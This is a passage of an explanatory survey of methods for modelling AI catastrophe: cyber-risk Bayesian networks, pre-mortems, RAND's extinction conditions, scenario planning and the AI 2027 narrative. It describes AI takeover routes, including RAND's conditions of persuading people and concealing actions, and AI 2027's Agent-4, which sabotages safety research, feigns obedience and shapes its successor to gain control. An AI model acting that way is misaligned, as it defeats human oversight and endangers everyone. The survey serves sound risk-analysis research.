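With the AI of 2025, estimated damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios, and it rose most for amateur phishing (sending fraudulent messages to trick people into giving up money or information). It was significantly higher still with the hypothetical AI. Murray and colleagues found no single cause. In some scenarios AI mostly made attacks more likely to succeed, and in others it mostly brought in more attackers or raised the damage per attack. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor, in part because the simulated experts predicted that criminals who attacked more often would be caught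 more often. Neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently benefited more from AI.

Estimated damage fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransom attacks on large companies. The simulated experts suggested that clumsy AI tools might get in the way of skilled attackers. But they also tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline, leaving out the unlikely but very costly outcomes that had raised the baseline average. Part of the fall therefore comes from how the language model expressed its uncertainty, so the lower estimates don't show that AI made anyone safer.

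In the one scenario that both human and simulated experts estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by as much as 70%. These differences compounded when multiplied, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times as large. If the same gap exists in the other eight scenarios, their totals are too low. The team recommends against using the exact numbers for decisions.

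### A network built around a threshold

A month later, Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a different kind of model in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026). They start from a threshold for intolerable risk, partly because they find companies' own cyber thresholds vague, and ask which variables determine whether the world has crossed it.

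The Berkeley tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is a variable with several possible states and each arrow shows that one variable affects the probabilities of another. SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks, but they describe one attack at a time, whereas the Berkeley network is meant to describe the wider situation, including the defenders.

The sample threshold is that AI changes attackers' methods so much that defenders can't keep up, or that the threat changes very rapidly. The Berkeley team divides this into six areas, including social engineering, which means deceiving people instead of breaking into machines. Their case study in that area is phishing. The variables include how credible a message is, how well AI writes, the type of attacker, how often defences detect the messages and how quickly defenders adapt.

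They then look for evidence on each variable. For the quality of AI-written messages, they cite a 2024 experiment by Fred Heiding and colleagues in which 54% of recipients clicked a link in a message from an automated system, about the same as for messages by human experts and far above the 12% for ordinary phishing. In the same experiment, an AI model detected 97% of phishing messages without a false alarm, which is evidence about the defence. For volume, they cite industry counts of about 275,000 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025. The counts rose fourfold, but they don't measure how much of the increase is due to AI.

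Once a network has probabilities, an analyst can use it to reason backward from an outcome to its likely causes. In the warehouse with one detector, the sprinklers fail with probability 0.069. If we learn only that they failed, the probability that the detector was at fault rises from 0.05 to 0.05 ÷ 0.069, or about 0.72. The probability that the valve was at fault rises from 0.02 to about 0.29. An analyst could likewise assume that the phishing threshold has been crossed and see which variables are the most likely causes. They could also change one variable and see how much the risk changes.

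Even when a network can't predict much, its builders have to state what would have to be true for the event to occur, which Jackson and colleagues consider useful for catastrophes with no history. But the network needs many probabilities. If a variable has three possible states and depends on four others with three states each, someone has to specify its probabilities for 81 combinations. Adding a fifth such variable raises that to 243. Calculation also can't settle how much risk is intolerable, which the Berkeley team regards as a question for society.

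### How the workshop compared them

The report of the 22-expert workshop, published in September 2026, compares the two proposals. People who worked on each proposal helped write the report, so the comparison is not independent.

| | SaferAI's cyber models | Berkeley network |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A type of attacker, target and attack | A threshold for intolerable risk |
| Main parts | Attackers, attempts, stages and damage | Variables describing AI, attackers and defences |
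| Defences | Held constant | Included as variables |
| Result | Expected damage per year | Probability of crossing the threshold |
| Published application | Nine scenarios with estimates | An illustrative phishing case study |

Jackson and colleagues report an emerging consensus at the workshop that the field will need several models, because people will use them to answer different questions. Deciding whether an AI system has crossed a threshold requires a model that shows clearly where the threshold lies, while choosing between safeguards requires one that traces how each would interrupt an attack. Two models might also give very different estimates of the damage in dollars but rank the same safeguard first, which would be a reason to trust the ranking.

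Both approaches have trouble with change over time. During an attack, which may last weeks, defenders respond and attackers adjust. From one year to the next, both sides also acquire better AI. A standard Bayesian network can't contain a loop in which attack and defence affect each other. Modellers can add time steps or simulate the two sides separately, but each addition requires more estimates. They could instead keep the models simple and replace them often, but workshop participants doubted that the field had the resources to keep up.

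They also worried that using language models as experts was circular, since the systems providing the estimates are of the same kind as those being assessed. More capable systems might recognise what the estimates were for, which could bias their answers.

### The precursor states that come out

Attack chains most clearly reveal bottlenecks. If an attack has three stages with success probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the whole attack succeeds with probability 0.081. If AI raises the hardest stage to 0.3, the attack becomes three times as likely to succeed. If AI instead makes one of the easy stages certain, the total rises only to 0.09. An evaluator with limited time should therefore test whether a model helps with the hard stage. For the same reason, SaferAI did not ask its experts to estimate AI's effect on stages that attackers already pass at least 85% of the time.

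The bottleneck in an attack can also change. In SaferAI's ransom scenario, gaining higher access rights was harder than moving between machines for attackers without AI. With the AI of late 2025, moving between machines was the harder stage. A test designed around last year's hardest stage may therefore target the wrong one.

Cost is another way to find bottlenecks, and it is closer to Schneier's original idea. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A framework for evaluating emerging cyberattack capabilities of AI*, count a stage as a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of an attack's resources, then measure how much AI reduces its cost. Murray and colleagues prefer probabilities because they suit more kinds of risk and because a single cost figure has to combine money, time and knowledge, but they concede that cost gives a simpler picture of how much AI helps. Cost can also show a change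 that probability misses. If an attack already succeeds reliably but takes a team of specialists six months, AI could make it far more common without changing its chance of success.

SaferAI's models account for that by including the number of attackers and the number of attempts, which makes scale a precursor state. Attacker skill is another. The Berkeley paper describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort 17 organisations in one month. By November, Anthropic had reported a Chinese state-sponsored spying campaign in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing a network on such incidents by giving it only the earlier data and checking whether it would have predicted them.

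### Routes and harms outside the tree

An attack tree contains only the routes that somebody put in it. Standard Bayesian networks can include a "leak" term, a small probability that the outcome occurs in a way the model leaves out, like the "other" category in older risk analyses. SaferAI set this term to zero for simplicity. It also favoured familiar attacks when choosing scenarios. Murray and colleagues defend this choice on the grounds that new kinds of attack are likely to be a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That is reasonable for a yearly forecast of cybercrime, but less so for a search for catastrophes.

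Some dangers are hard to express as a multiple of a baseline. If no amateur currently attacks a certain kind of target, the baseline is zero, and any multiple of it is also zero. Someone then has to propose an absolute number of future attacks with no past ones to go by.

The models have a related weakness in handling rare, extreme attacks. They represent experts' uncertainty about average damage, but an average is a poor guide when most of the harm could come from one enormous attack. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such cases separately.

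Attack trees don't cover harm without an attacker, such as accidents, because the root of the tree is an attacker's goal. Loss of control is an awkward case because an AI system might act as the adversary, but there is no non-AI baseline for comparison and, as the workshop found, no equivalent of ATT&CK that lists the stages. SaferAI's method paper includes loss of control in its intended scope, but the team has since said that it is taking a very different, more qualitative approach to that risk.

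### When the benchmark is a poor stand-in

The models link benchmark results to stages of an attack, and for some stages the link is weak. SaferAI found no suitable benchmark for social engineering, so its estimates for deceiving people rest on tests of hacking and finding software flaws. Yet amateur phishing showed the largest increase with the AI of 2025. That result may well be right, given the click rates in Heiding's experiment, but it comes mainly from the simulated experts' general beliefs about AI and email, and the benchmark scores contribute little.

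Murray and colleagues agree that it would be better to measure AI's effect directly, by comparing people who attempt an attack with and without its help. But they say such studies are expensive and sometimes impossible, since nobody can run a realistic trial of a state's best hackers attacking a government. Trials can also test only existing AI, whereas experts can estimate what would follow if a future model solved a harder task.

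One critic has argued that the modellers should skip the stages. Experts could look at everything known about a new AI model and estimate the annual damage directly, allowing for effects the risk models leave out, such as companies spending more on security as losses grow. SaferAI's team replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that experts asked about total damage tend to each imagine a different scenario. Separate stages also show where the risk comes from, which a single total does not. The critic was unconvinced and suspected that agreement on narrow questions hides disagreement about how to combine the answers.

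SaferAI's own method paper partly supports the critic. It acknowledges that an expert judging a broad outcome may allow for routes that a detailed breakdown omits. The team also conceded that relying on two benchmarks is probably the main limitation of its current models, and that some of its experts complained that a task had little to do with the stage they were estimating. It plans to add evidence from simulated computer networks, records of what AI models did during tests, and real incidents. It also hopes to collect direct estimates of the broad outcome alongside the detailed ones and use them to check the models, but has so far lacked the time and the money to pay the experts.

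## Pre-mortems and exercises that assume the worst has happened

A fault tree or attack tree includes only the causes that somebody thought of and was willing to mention. A pre-mortem is a group exercise for bringing out more of them, in which team members imagine that their plan has already failed and explain why. The psychologist Gary Klein, in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), contrasts it with a medical post-mortem, which can help other people but comes too late for the patient. A team does a pre-mortem before starting work, while it can still save the project.

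### Klein's procedure

The exercise has five steps:

1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the plan has failed spectacularly.
3. Each person spends a few minutes alone, writing down every reason they can think of for the failure.
4. The team pools the reasons. Everyone reads out one from their list, starting with the project manager, and they keep going until they have recorded them all.
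5. The project manager reviews the reasons and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

In a pre-mortem, a team assumes that its plan has failed and explains what went wrong, whereas in an ordinary review it considers what might go wrong. In an older version, which the National Weather Service's *The Pre-Mortem* takes from Klein's 2003 book *The Power of Intuition*, the leader pretends to see in a crystal ball that the plan has been a "complete, total, embarrassing disaster", but the ball doesn't show why.

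Klein thinks a pre-mortem helps because many people keep their doubts to themselves while a team is planning. Once the leader has told the team to imagine that the project failed, someone who points out a weakness is only doing what the leader asked. In one session, on software for military planners, a man who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting warned that one of the algorithms would take hours to run on some of the laptops in the field. It turned out that the developers already had a much faster version but had been reluctant to mention it. In another session, an executive at a large company suggested that a billion-dollar environmental project had "failed" because interest faded when the chief executive retired.

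### Where the 30% figure comes from

Klein supports the method with one experiment, which Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989 as *Back to the Future*. According to Klein, it found that imagining a future outcome has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying its causes. Others have repeated the claim in stronger forms. For example, the Uncertainty Project's *Pre-Mortem*, a guide for managers, describes a 30% improvement in people's ability to forecast risks accurately.

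In an experiment, Mitchell and colleagues compared people who explained an outcome as though it had certainly happened with people who explained one that might happen. Those who treated it as certain gave about 30% more reasons, which suggests that a person who would normally think of ten reasons would think of thirteen. *The premortem*, a review of the evidence for the method, points out that the researchers did not assess how good the reasons were, so the extra three could all be wrong.

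A longer list can still help someone building a fault tree, who can examine each suggested cause and discard the bad ones. But the experiment gives no reason to trust a cause more because it came from a pre-mortem.

### Effects on confidence

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, tested how a pre-mortem affects people's confidence in a plan. They had 178 university students assess a plan for a lockdown against H1N1 influenza, each using one of five procedures. Some students did a pre-mortem, while others listed the plan's pros and cons, or only its cons. The pre-mortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as either kind of list. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group. Veinott and colleagues thought the method worked by treating the failure as certain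 and by focusing attention on the reasons for it.

Neither this study nor the 1989 study measured how accurate the named risks were. Mitchell and colleagues counted reasons, and Veinott and colleagues measured confidence. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident, and the students might have become more doubtful about a good plan.

A later experiment helps separate the effect of certainty from the effect of failure. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, gave 53 students a university's plan to respond to a possible security breach by requiring everyone to change their email password within five days. One group imagined that the plan had completely failed, another that it had completely succeeded, and a third did an unrelated task. The first two groups both treated their outcome as certain, but only those who imagined failure differed from the third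 group, and their confidence fell. Working backward from a certain outcome therefore made people more cautious only when the outcome was bad.

In a second experiment, with 43 students, Keysor and colleagues found no significant difference in confidence between those who did a pre-mortem alone and those who did one in a group. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

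### Whether teams find the right risks and act on them

The best evidence on the quality of the reasons comes from a 2016 experiment by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff, which *The premortem* describes in detail. They divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the pre-mortem. Every team then had 45 minutes to find the risks in the same project, which was to fit a new type of fuse to a torpedo. A panel of senior academics scored each risk for creativity and plausibility without knowing which method had produced it. A risk counted as "quality" if it scored above 70 on both.

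The pre-mortem teams found significantly more quality risks and proposed better changes to the plan. The scenario came from a real project, so the panel could also check the teams' lists against surprises that had occurred, and the pre-mortem teams were better at finding those too. This check is much closer to a test of foresight than counting reasons is, although it covers only one project. Nobody can repeat it for an AI catastrophe, because there is no historical case to check the lists against.

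Even a team that finds the right risks may do nothing about them. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams, 68 people in all, that did pre-mortems early in a year-long video game project. Each team named an average of 17.8 different reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to prevent it. One common reason was that the game was too complex, for example because it had too many levels, yet few teams simplified their designs.

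People may also explain an imagined failure in ways that excuse them. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports three studies and a pilot with 2,345 participants, who predicted sports results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. The pre-mortem reduced overconfidence, especially compared with imagining success. But participants who did a pre-mortem also blamed their imagined failures more on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and less on their own skill or effort. They were no more likely than the other participants to take action to improve their results.

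These participants were individuals working on personal tasks, so the finding may not carry over to companies. If it does, AI developers who imagined a catastrophe might blame a reckless competitor or a slow government before blaming their own decision to release a model. An organiser could guard against this by asking for causes within the group's control.

Organisations that use the method tend to be more positive about it. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run facilities for the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 pre-mortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear complex in South Carolina. The site credited the method with greatly improving its teams' ability to identify risks.

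### Few pre-mortems on AI catastrophe

Pre-mortems are popular in business, but very few have been published on AI catastrophe. *Making Responsible AI the Norm rather than the Exception* (2021) recommends that American defence and intelligence agencies use them to prepare for some of the worst outcomes of using AI, and compares them to the war games these agencies already hold. Meta's threat-modelling workshops may be the nearest equivalent inside an AI company.

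AI researchers more often use "pre-mortem" for a way of prompting a language model. In *InvThink* (2025), a model has to list possible harms, their consequences and ways to prevent them before it answers a user. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) includes a pre-mortem prompt for models that make forecasts. The model imagines that the consensus forecast was far too high, then that it was far too low, and each time works backward to the mistaken assumption. Klein's teams, by contrast, imagine only failure, which lowers their confidence. Both prompts are meant to improve a model's answers, not to study how AI could cause a catastrophe.

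The shortage may be partly because Klein's procedure needs a plan and someone with the authority to change it. A company could hold a pre-mortem on the release of a particular model, but it is harder to hold one on the development of AI as a whole because no one is in charge of it.

### RAND's extinction study

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which the RAND Corporation published in May 2025, is the fullest public exercise that starts from the worst outcome. RAND is an American research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the project, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

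Vermeer worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and all three were sceptical at the start. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. One convincing scenario would have refuted this hypothesis, but failing to find one would have been weaker evidence for it, since the team might have overlooked something.

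The team's end state was the death of every human being, so a global catastrophe or the collapse of society didn't count. They asked whether an AI could cause extinction if it tried, and set aside whether it would try. In a pre-mortem, by contrast, the leader declares at the start that the failure has happened, and nobody debates whether it was possible.

They examined three areas of threat: nuclear war, biological pathogens and climate change. From these they derived four conditions that an AI would have to meet:

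- It has an objective to cause extinction.
- It controls the key physical systems that create the threat.
- It can persuade people to help, and can hide its actions for long enough to succeed.
- It can carry on without people to support it.

The team concluded that an AI that didn't meet all four conditions would fail. In a fault tree, the conditions would be inputs to an AND gate, like Carlsmith's six premises. Vermeer doesn't claim that meeting all four would be enough, so the gate might need further inputs. Unlike Carlsmith, the team assigned no probabilities to the conditions, and Vermeer doubts that forecasts of the chance of extinction are much use to policymakers.

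The conditions are different kinds of precursor state. An evaluator can test a model's ability to persuade people or hide its actions. Testing a model in isolation would reveal little about its control of physical systems, which depends partly on what people connect it to, or its ability to carry on without people, which depends on how much of the economy machines can run by themselves. The objective concerns what an AI aims at rather than what it can do, and it need not originate with the AI. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the RAND report considers an AI that people have programmed to cause harm.

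Vermeer concludes that it would be very hard, but not impossible, for an AI to cause extinction. He writes that none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident, so the extinction would have to be deliberate. But he also thinks someone could plausibly build an AI that met all four conditions, "perhaps even unintentionally".

He opposes halting AI development, arguing that people care a great deal about its benefits and that the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He recommends AI safety research, which would also reduce lesser harms, and measures that make extinction from any cause less likely, such as reducing the number of nuclear weapons.

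### Losing control first

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, objected that the RAND team had studied the wrong step. It argued that those who seize power seldom do it by killing everyone, and instead show enough strength to make further resistance seem pointless. Its example was the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people in a country of 9 million.

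An AI might take control in a similar way, by force, persuasion or both. If people never regained control, the AI could later cause their extinction by any means and over any length of time. The Observatory therefore thinks an AI would need much less ability to put humanity on a path to extinction than to kill everyone directly. It also complained that RAND had given no reason why an advanced AI would keep to three areas of threat, and doubted that researchers could predict the plans of something far more intelligent than themselves.

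The Dutch example supports only the first part of this argument, that a population can give in after losing a tiny fraction of its members. The occupation ended within five years, largely because of foreign armies, while the Observatory's argument depends on a permanent loss of control. The Observatory accepts that its scenario is speculative and that calculation would do little to prove or disprove it.

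RAND's four conditions could survive the Observatory's objection, which is mainly about their timing. An AI wouldn't have to meet all four at once. It could take control while it still relied on people to keep power stations and factories running, and become independent of people decades later. All four conditions would hold by the time of the extinction, but people would have lost the chance to prevent it long before, so the fourth condition would come too late to serve as a warning.

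RAND's narrower question is also worth asking. Hundreds of AI researchers have signed a statement naming extinction as a risk, so it makes sense to examine that claim. Extinction is also clearly defined, while researchers disagree about what counts as loss of control. Some of the obstacles RAND considered are physical, such as the size of the human population and its spread across the planet. These don't depend on how an AI thinks, so researchers can study them without predicting its plans.

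The Observatory approved of RAND's decision to focus on what an AI could do instead of what it would want. It also found the full report more nuanced than Vermeer's article, and considered some of the report's findings alarming even where RAND did not go as far as predicting extinction. The narrow question about extinction becomes misleading when readers treat "AI would find it very hard to kill everyone" as an answer to whether AI could permanently end human control.

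### How the end state determines the precursors

RAND's fourth condition follows from the team's strict definition. Vermeer explains that an AI would have to carry on without people because reaching complete extinction would take further action even after society began to collapse. If the end state were the collapse itself, that reason would no longer apply. If the end state were permanent loss of control, people could remain alive and keep the machines running, and the AI wouldn't need an objective to cause extinction either.

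Other analyses start from wider end states and arrive at different causes.

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, consider events that kill all or almost all humans. They wrote the taxonomy mainly to answer people in policy debates who ask how AI could possibly do this. They first ask whether the killing was intended and, if so, whether by a state, another institution, an individual or the AI itself. An analyst who considers only an AI's own objective would examine just the last of these cases. Critch and Tsimerman also include unintended events, whereas Vermeer rules out accidents in the scenarios his team studied.

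*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) defines the end state even more broadly. It counts any catastrophe from which humanity could not recover as existential, including a permanent dystopia in which people survive. The causes it examines include accidents within organisations and competition that pushes developers to release unsafe systems.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) covers extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. It argues that a single "rogue AI" cannot represent all the ways these could happen, because deployed systems may interact and organisations may fail. It also raises the question of why attempts at recovery would fail. The question arises because collapse and disempowerment leave survivors, who might rebuild or regain power.

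| Analysis | End state | Precursors it brings out |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | Every human dies | An AI's objective, physical control, persuasion and concealment, independence from people |
| Critch and Tsimerman | All or almost all humans die | Intent to kill among states, institutions, individuals or AI, and routes without intent |
| *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* | Humanity cannot recover | Malicious use, competitive pressure, organisational accidents, rogue AI |
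| *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* | Extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment | The same broad causes, interactions between systems, and failed safeguards and recovery |

These differences arise partly because the two sources address different questions. RAND asked what an AI would need in order to succeed, while *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* surveys how people and institutions might let things go wrong. The choice of end state also matters. A wider end state admits causes that a narrow one excludes, though it also makes the list longer and vaguer. RAND's four conditions are specific enough for an analyst to check whether an AI meets them. "Competitive pressure" already exists to some degree, so an analyst would have to decide how much of it to treat as a warning.

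The choice of which catastrophe to start from is also partly moral. Barrett and Baum deliberately left "major global catastrophe" almost undefined in their fault tree because defining it raises questions such as how much the lives of distant future generations matter. Someone who thinks permanent subjection to an AI would be about as bad as extinction has reason to start from loss of control and look for precursors that appear while people can still refuse to hand over power.

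## Forward scenarios: event trees, narratives and games

An analyst working forward doesn't need to know how things will end. But almost every step could go several ways, and nobody can follow every branch, so each forward method is partly a way of choosing among them.

### The warehouse as an event tree

The warehouse's event tree uses the same probabilities as its fault tree: 0.1 that a fire occurs in a given year, 0.95 that the detector works and 0.98 that the valve opens. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path.

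| Fire | Detector | Valve | Ending | Probability per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | – | Nothing happens | 0.9 |
| Yes | Works | Works | Fire put out, stock wet | 0.0931 |
| Yes | Works | Sticks | Warehouse burns | 0.0019 |
| Yes | Fails | – | Warehouse burns | 0.005 |

The four probabilities add up to 1 because the year must end in exactly one of these ways. The warehouse burns in two of them, with a total probability of 0.0069, the same as in the fault tree.

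The event tree also gives a probability for the wet stock, which the fault tree left out. About once in 11 years, the sprinklers put out a fire and soak the stock. Suppose water damage costs $50,000 and a burned warehouse costs $500,000. On average, the owner then loses more per year to water damage ($4,655) than to burning ($3,450).

The tree grows quickly, though. If each safeguard can work or fail, ten safeguards give up to 1,024 paths. Engineers can remove many of these paths, since the valve makes no difference once the detector has failed. An analyst of AI has a harder job because governments and companies can act in many ways rather than just two.

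### One path for each risk

An analyst can limit the branches by following a single path. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) does this for six widely discussed risks, following each from a hazard, through an event, to a consequence.

| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | A model with CBRN capabilities | Someone releases a CBRN agent | Mass injury and death |
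| Cyber offence | A model with offensive cyber capabilities | A cyberattack | Damage to infrastructure and supply chains, more conflict |
| Sudden loss of control | A superintelligent AI | The AI makes weapons | Human extinction |
| Gradual loss of control | AIs with general capabilities | AI displaces human labour | People lose their autonomy |
| Environmental | Energy-hungry data centres | Greater use of carbon-intensive energy | Environmental harm |
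| Geopolitical | Unstable relations between countries | Almost anything | War |

Chin included CBRN weapons, cyber offence and sudden loss of control because AI companies already test for the abilities behind them. The environmental and geopolitical paths start from conditions that no test of a model would detect, such as a data centre's power supply or tension between governments.

The paths also show where someone could intervene. For sudden loss of control, most of the measures come early, such as halting development when models get close to automating AI research. For gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI that does many jobs well. Most people want such AI, so the measures come later, in how society adopts it and provides for people who can no longer earn a living. Chin compares this risk to the "flash crash" of 2010. Automated trading had spread over years before algorithms reacting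 to one another helped wipe almost $1 trillion off American share prices within half an hour.

Some of Chin's paths lack detail. If almost any event could start a war, an evaluator has nothing specific to look for. For sudden loss of control, Chin had to borrow a fictional story, because people who write about that risk tend to argue that catastrophe is the default outcome and don't describe the physical steps. Chin assigns no probabilities and offers each path as only one example of how the risk could unfold. The paths are also only partly forward scenarios, because Chin chose six known catastrophes first and then traced a path to each. This method was unlikely to identify other catastrophes.

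### Scenario planning

Scenario planning follows several branches at once, so planners can check how a strategy would do in different futures without knowing which one is coming. This family of methods includes the scenario analysis that Koessler and Schuett recommended to AI companies. Convergence Analysis, a group that researches AI strategy, recommends scenario planning because forecasts about AI are unreliable. In one tournament, for example, skilled forecasters and specialists debated the risk of extinction from AI for months without agreeing.

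The planner combines "strategic parameters" instead of driving forces, then tests a strategy in each resulting scenario. Strategic parameters are uncertain features of the world that affect which strategy would work. For instance, the economist Anton Korinek considered three possible timings for AGI: about 5 years, about 20 years, and "business as usual". Anthropic considered three levels of difficulty in making AI safe. Convergence Analysis combines the two sets into a grid of nine scenarios.

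Considering timing together with the difficulty of safety can change which timeline a planner prefers. AGI in 20 years leaves more time to prepare than AGI in 5, but if safety turns out to be easy, getting the benefits sooner might be better. The grid also helps the planner decide what to forecast. If a strategy works in only some of the nine worlds, the planner needs to know how likely those worlds are.

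A strategy also has to work over the long term. Convergence Analysis points out that a constant 1% yearly risk of catastrophe adds up to about 63% over a century, so holding the yearly risk at a low level isn't enough.

The grid soon becomes unmanageable as variables are added. Hua and Belfield used five variables to study whether the European Union could enforce its competition law as AI developed, which gave 486 combinations. They mostly examined the variables one at a time, so they missed the effects of combining them. Kilian and colleagues used 14 parameters, which gave 15,116,544 combinations. They surveyed experts on what to expect and used a computer to group the answers into four scenarios. Four is a manageable number, but as Convergence Analysis notes, the scenarios are only as good a guide to the future as the experts' forecasts. People turned to scenario planning because they doubted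 such forecasts.

### *AI 2027*

A narrative follows one path in much more detail. The best-known example, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), describes month by month how AI could become far more capable than people by the end of 2027. According to Rodriguez and Cox, millions of people have read it, including the American vice president, JD Vance.

The AI Futures Project team started from the present and wrote the story up to mid-2025. They then repeatedly asked "what would happen next" until they reached an ending, threw the draft away and started again, many times. They drew on trends, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they weren't trying to reach any particular ending. The first ending they finished was a disaster, and they then wrote a more hopeful branch from roughly the same starting point.

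The story is about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to do AI research, with each model helping to build the next. In early 2026 AI makes the company's progress in algorithms 50% faster, and by September 2027 about 50 times faster.

OpenBrain keeps its best model secret because it gains more from using it internally than from selling it. In January 2027, only about 200 people at the company and 50 government officials are supposed to know what the model can do. Britain's AI safety institute has an agreement to see models before deployment, but OpenBrain defines deployment as release outside the company, so it doesn't show the institute the model.

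China then steals the model, and its leading company stays only a few months behind. When OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that a later model, Agent-4, is sabotaging safety research, the team asks the company to stop using it. The evidence is circumstantial, and a pause might give China the lead. After a whistleblower tells the press, the government sets up a joint oversight committee with the company. In the disastrous ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 secretly designs its successor to serve Agent-4's interests, officials come to depend on that successor, and by 2030 AI controls almost everything and kills nearly everyone. In the hopeful ending, the company slows down, switches to a safer design, and succeeds.

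A fault tree could include "oversight fails" as a box. The narrative suggests how oversight might fail, through an agreement with a loophole and a theft that makes a pause look too risky. It also describes a route that is hard to place in Barrett and Baum's fault tree, which requires the AI to defeat containment. Agent-4 doesn't try to escape, because people will give it more power if it stays and seems obedient. The narrative acknowledges that this could be wrong, since a misaligned AI might have reasons to leave. If it is right, tests of whether a model can escape would miss this route.

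In episode 50 of the AXRP podcast (2026), Eli Lifland, one of the authors, put the point of no return in late 2027, more than two years before the deaths. He also thought it less than 50% likely that a misaligned AI would kill everyone. The story therefore illustrates what the Existential Risk Observatory stressed in its reply to RAND, that people lose control long before anyone dies and extinction may not follow.

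The hopeful ending was harder to write. The authors tried for some time to write a version in which people needed much longer than two or three months to make AI safe, but Lifland said they couldn't find political assumptions that seemed realistic. He considered this a useful result, though it is evidence about what a few well-informed people found believable, which is weaker than evidence about what governments would do.

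### How the forecasts have fared

*AI 2027* contains dates and numbers, so people can check it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) estimated that the measurable quantities were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. They judged that most of the events the story described were on schedule.

The individual results were mixed. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The authors graded their own predictions, though they published a spreadsheet of every numerical prediction and its result.

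The title of *AI 2027* caused some confusion. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* emphasised that the most likely single year for an event can be earlier than the median, the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. At publication, the authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their medians ranged from 2028 to 2035, according to the AI Futures Project.

Those forecasts have since moved later and then earlier. Lifland told AXRP that Kokotajlo's median for AGI had slipped from 2028 to about 2030. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for AI that can take over coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) again shortened the team's forecasts slightly.

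The largest change came in November 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from these figures that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast, a level the scenario did not reach until five months later. They all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

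The story has done better on this point than the statistical model its authors built afterwards. Less than three months before the update, even the most aggressive version of that model gave less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. METR's estimate is uncertain, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace considered unsurprising. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that several other prominent forecasters also expect very rapid progress, but that many people remain sceptical.

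The story was less accurate about competition. It puts one American company far ahead, an assumption that the MIRI researcher Max Harms questioned soon after publication. By early 2026 several companies were close to the lead. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) therefore gives OpenBrain two rivals that are only a month behind. The original story's good record on revenue and test scores is little evidence for or against the events that make it a catastrophe, such as an AI secretly working against its developer and gaining control of the government.

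### The dispute over speed

The most detailed criticism concerns the forecasts published alongside the story. One method used a "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that AI can complete 80% of the time. The authors gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. A pseudonymous physicist, titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, showed what this implies. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the total time for all later doublings can't exceed a fixed limit:

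4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The curve therefore reaches infinity before the end of 2029, wherever it starts. Another critic, Peter Johnson, changed the starting point from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model's most likely date for superhuman coding AI was still mid-2026. titotal argued that little evidence supported this particular curve, and that the authors had treated the 10% figure as certain.

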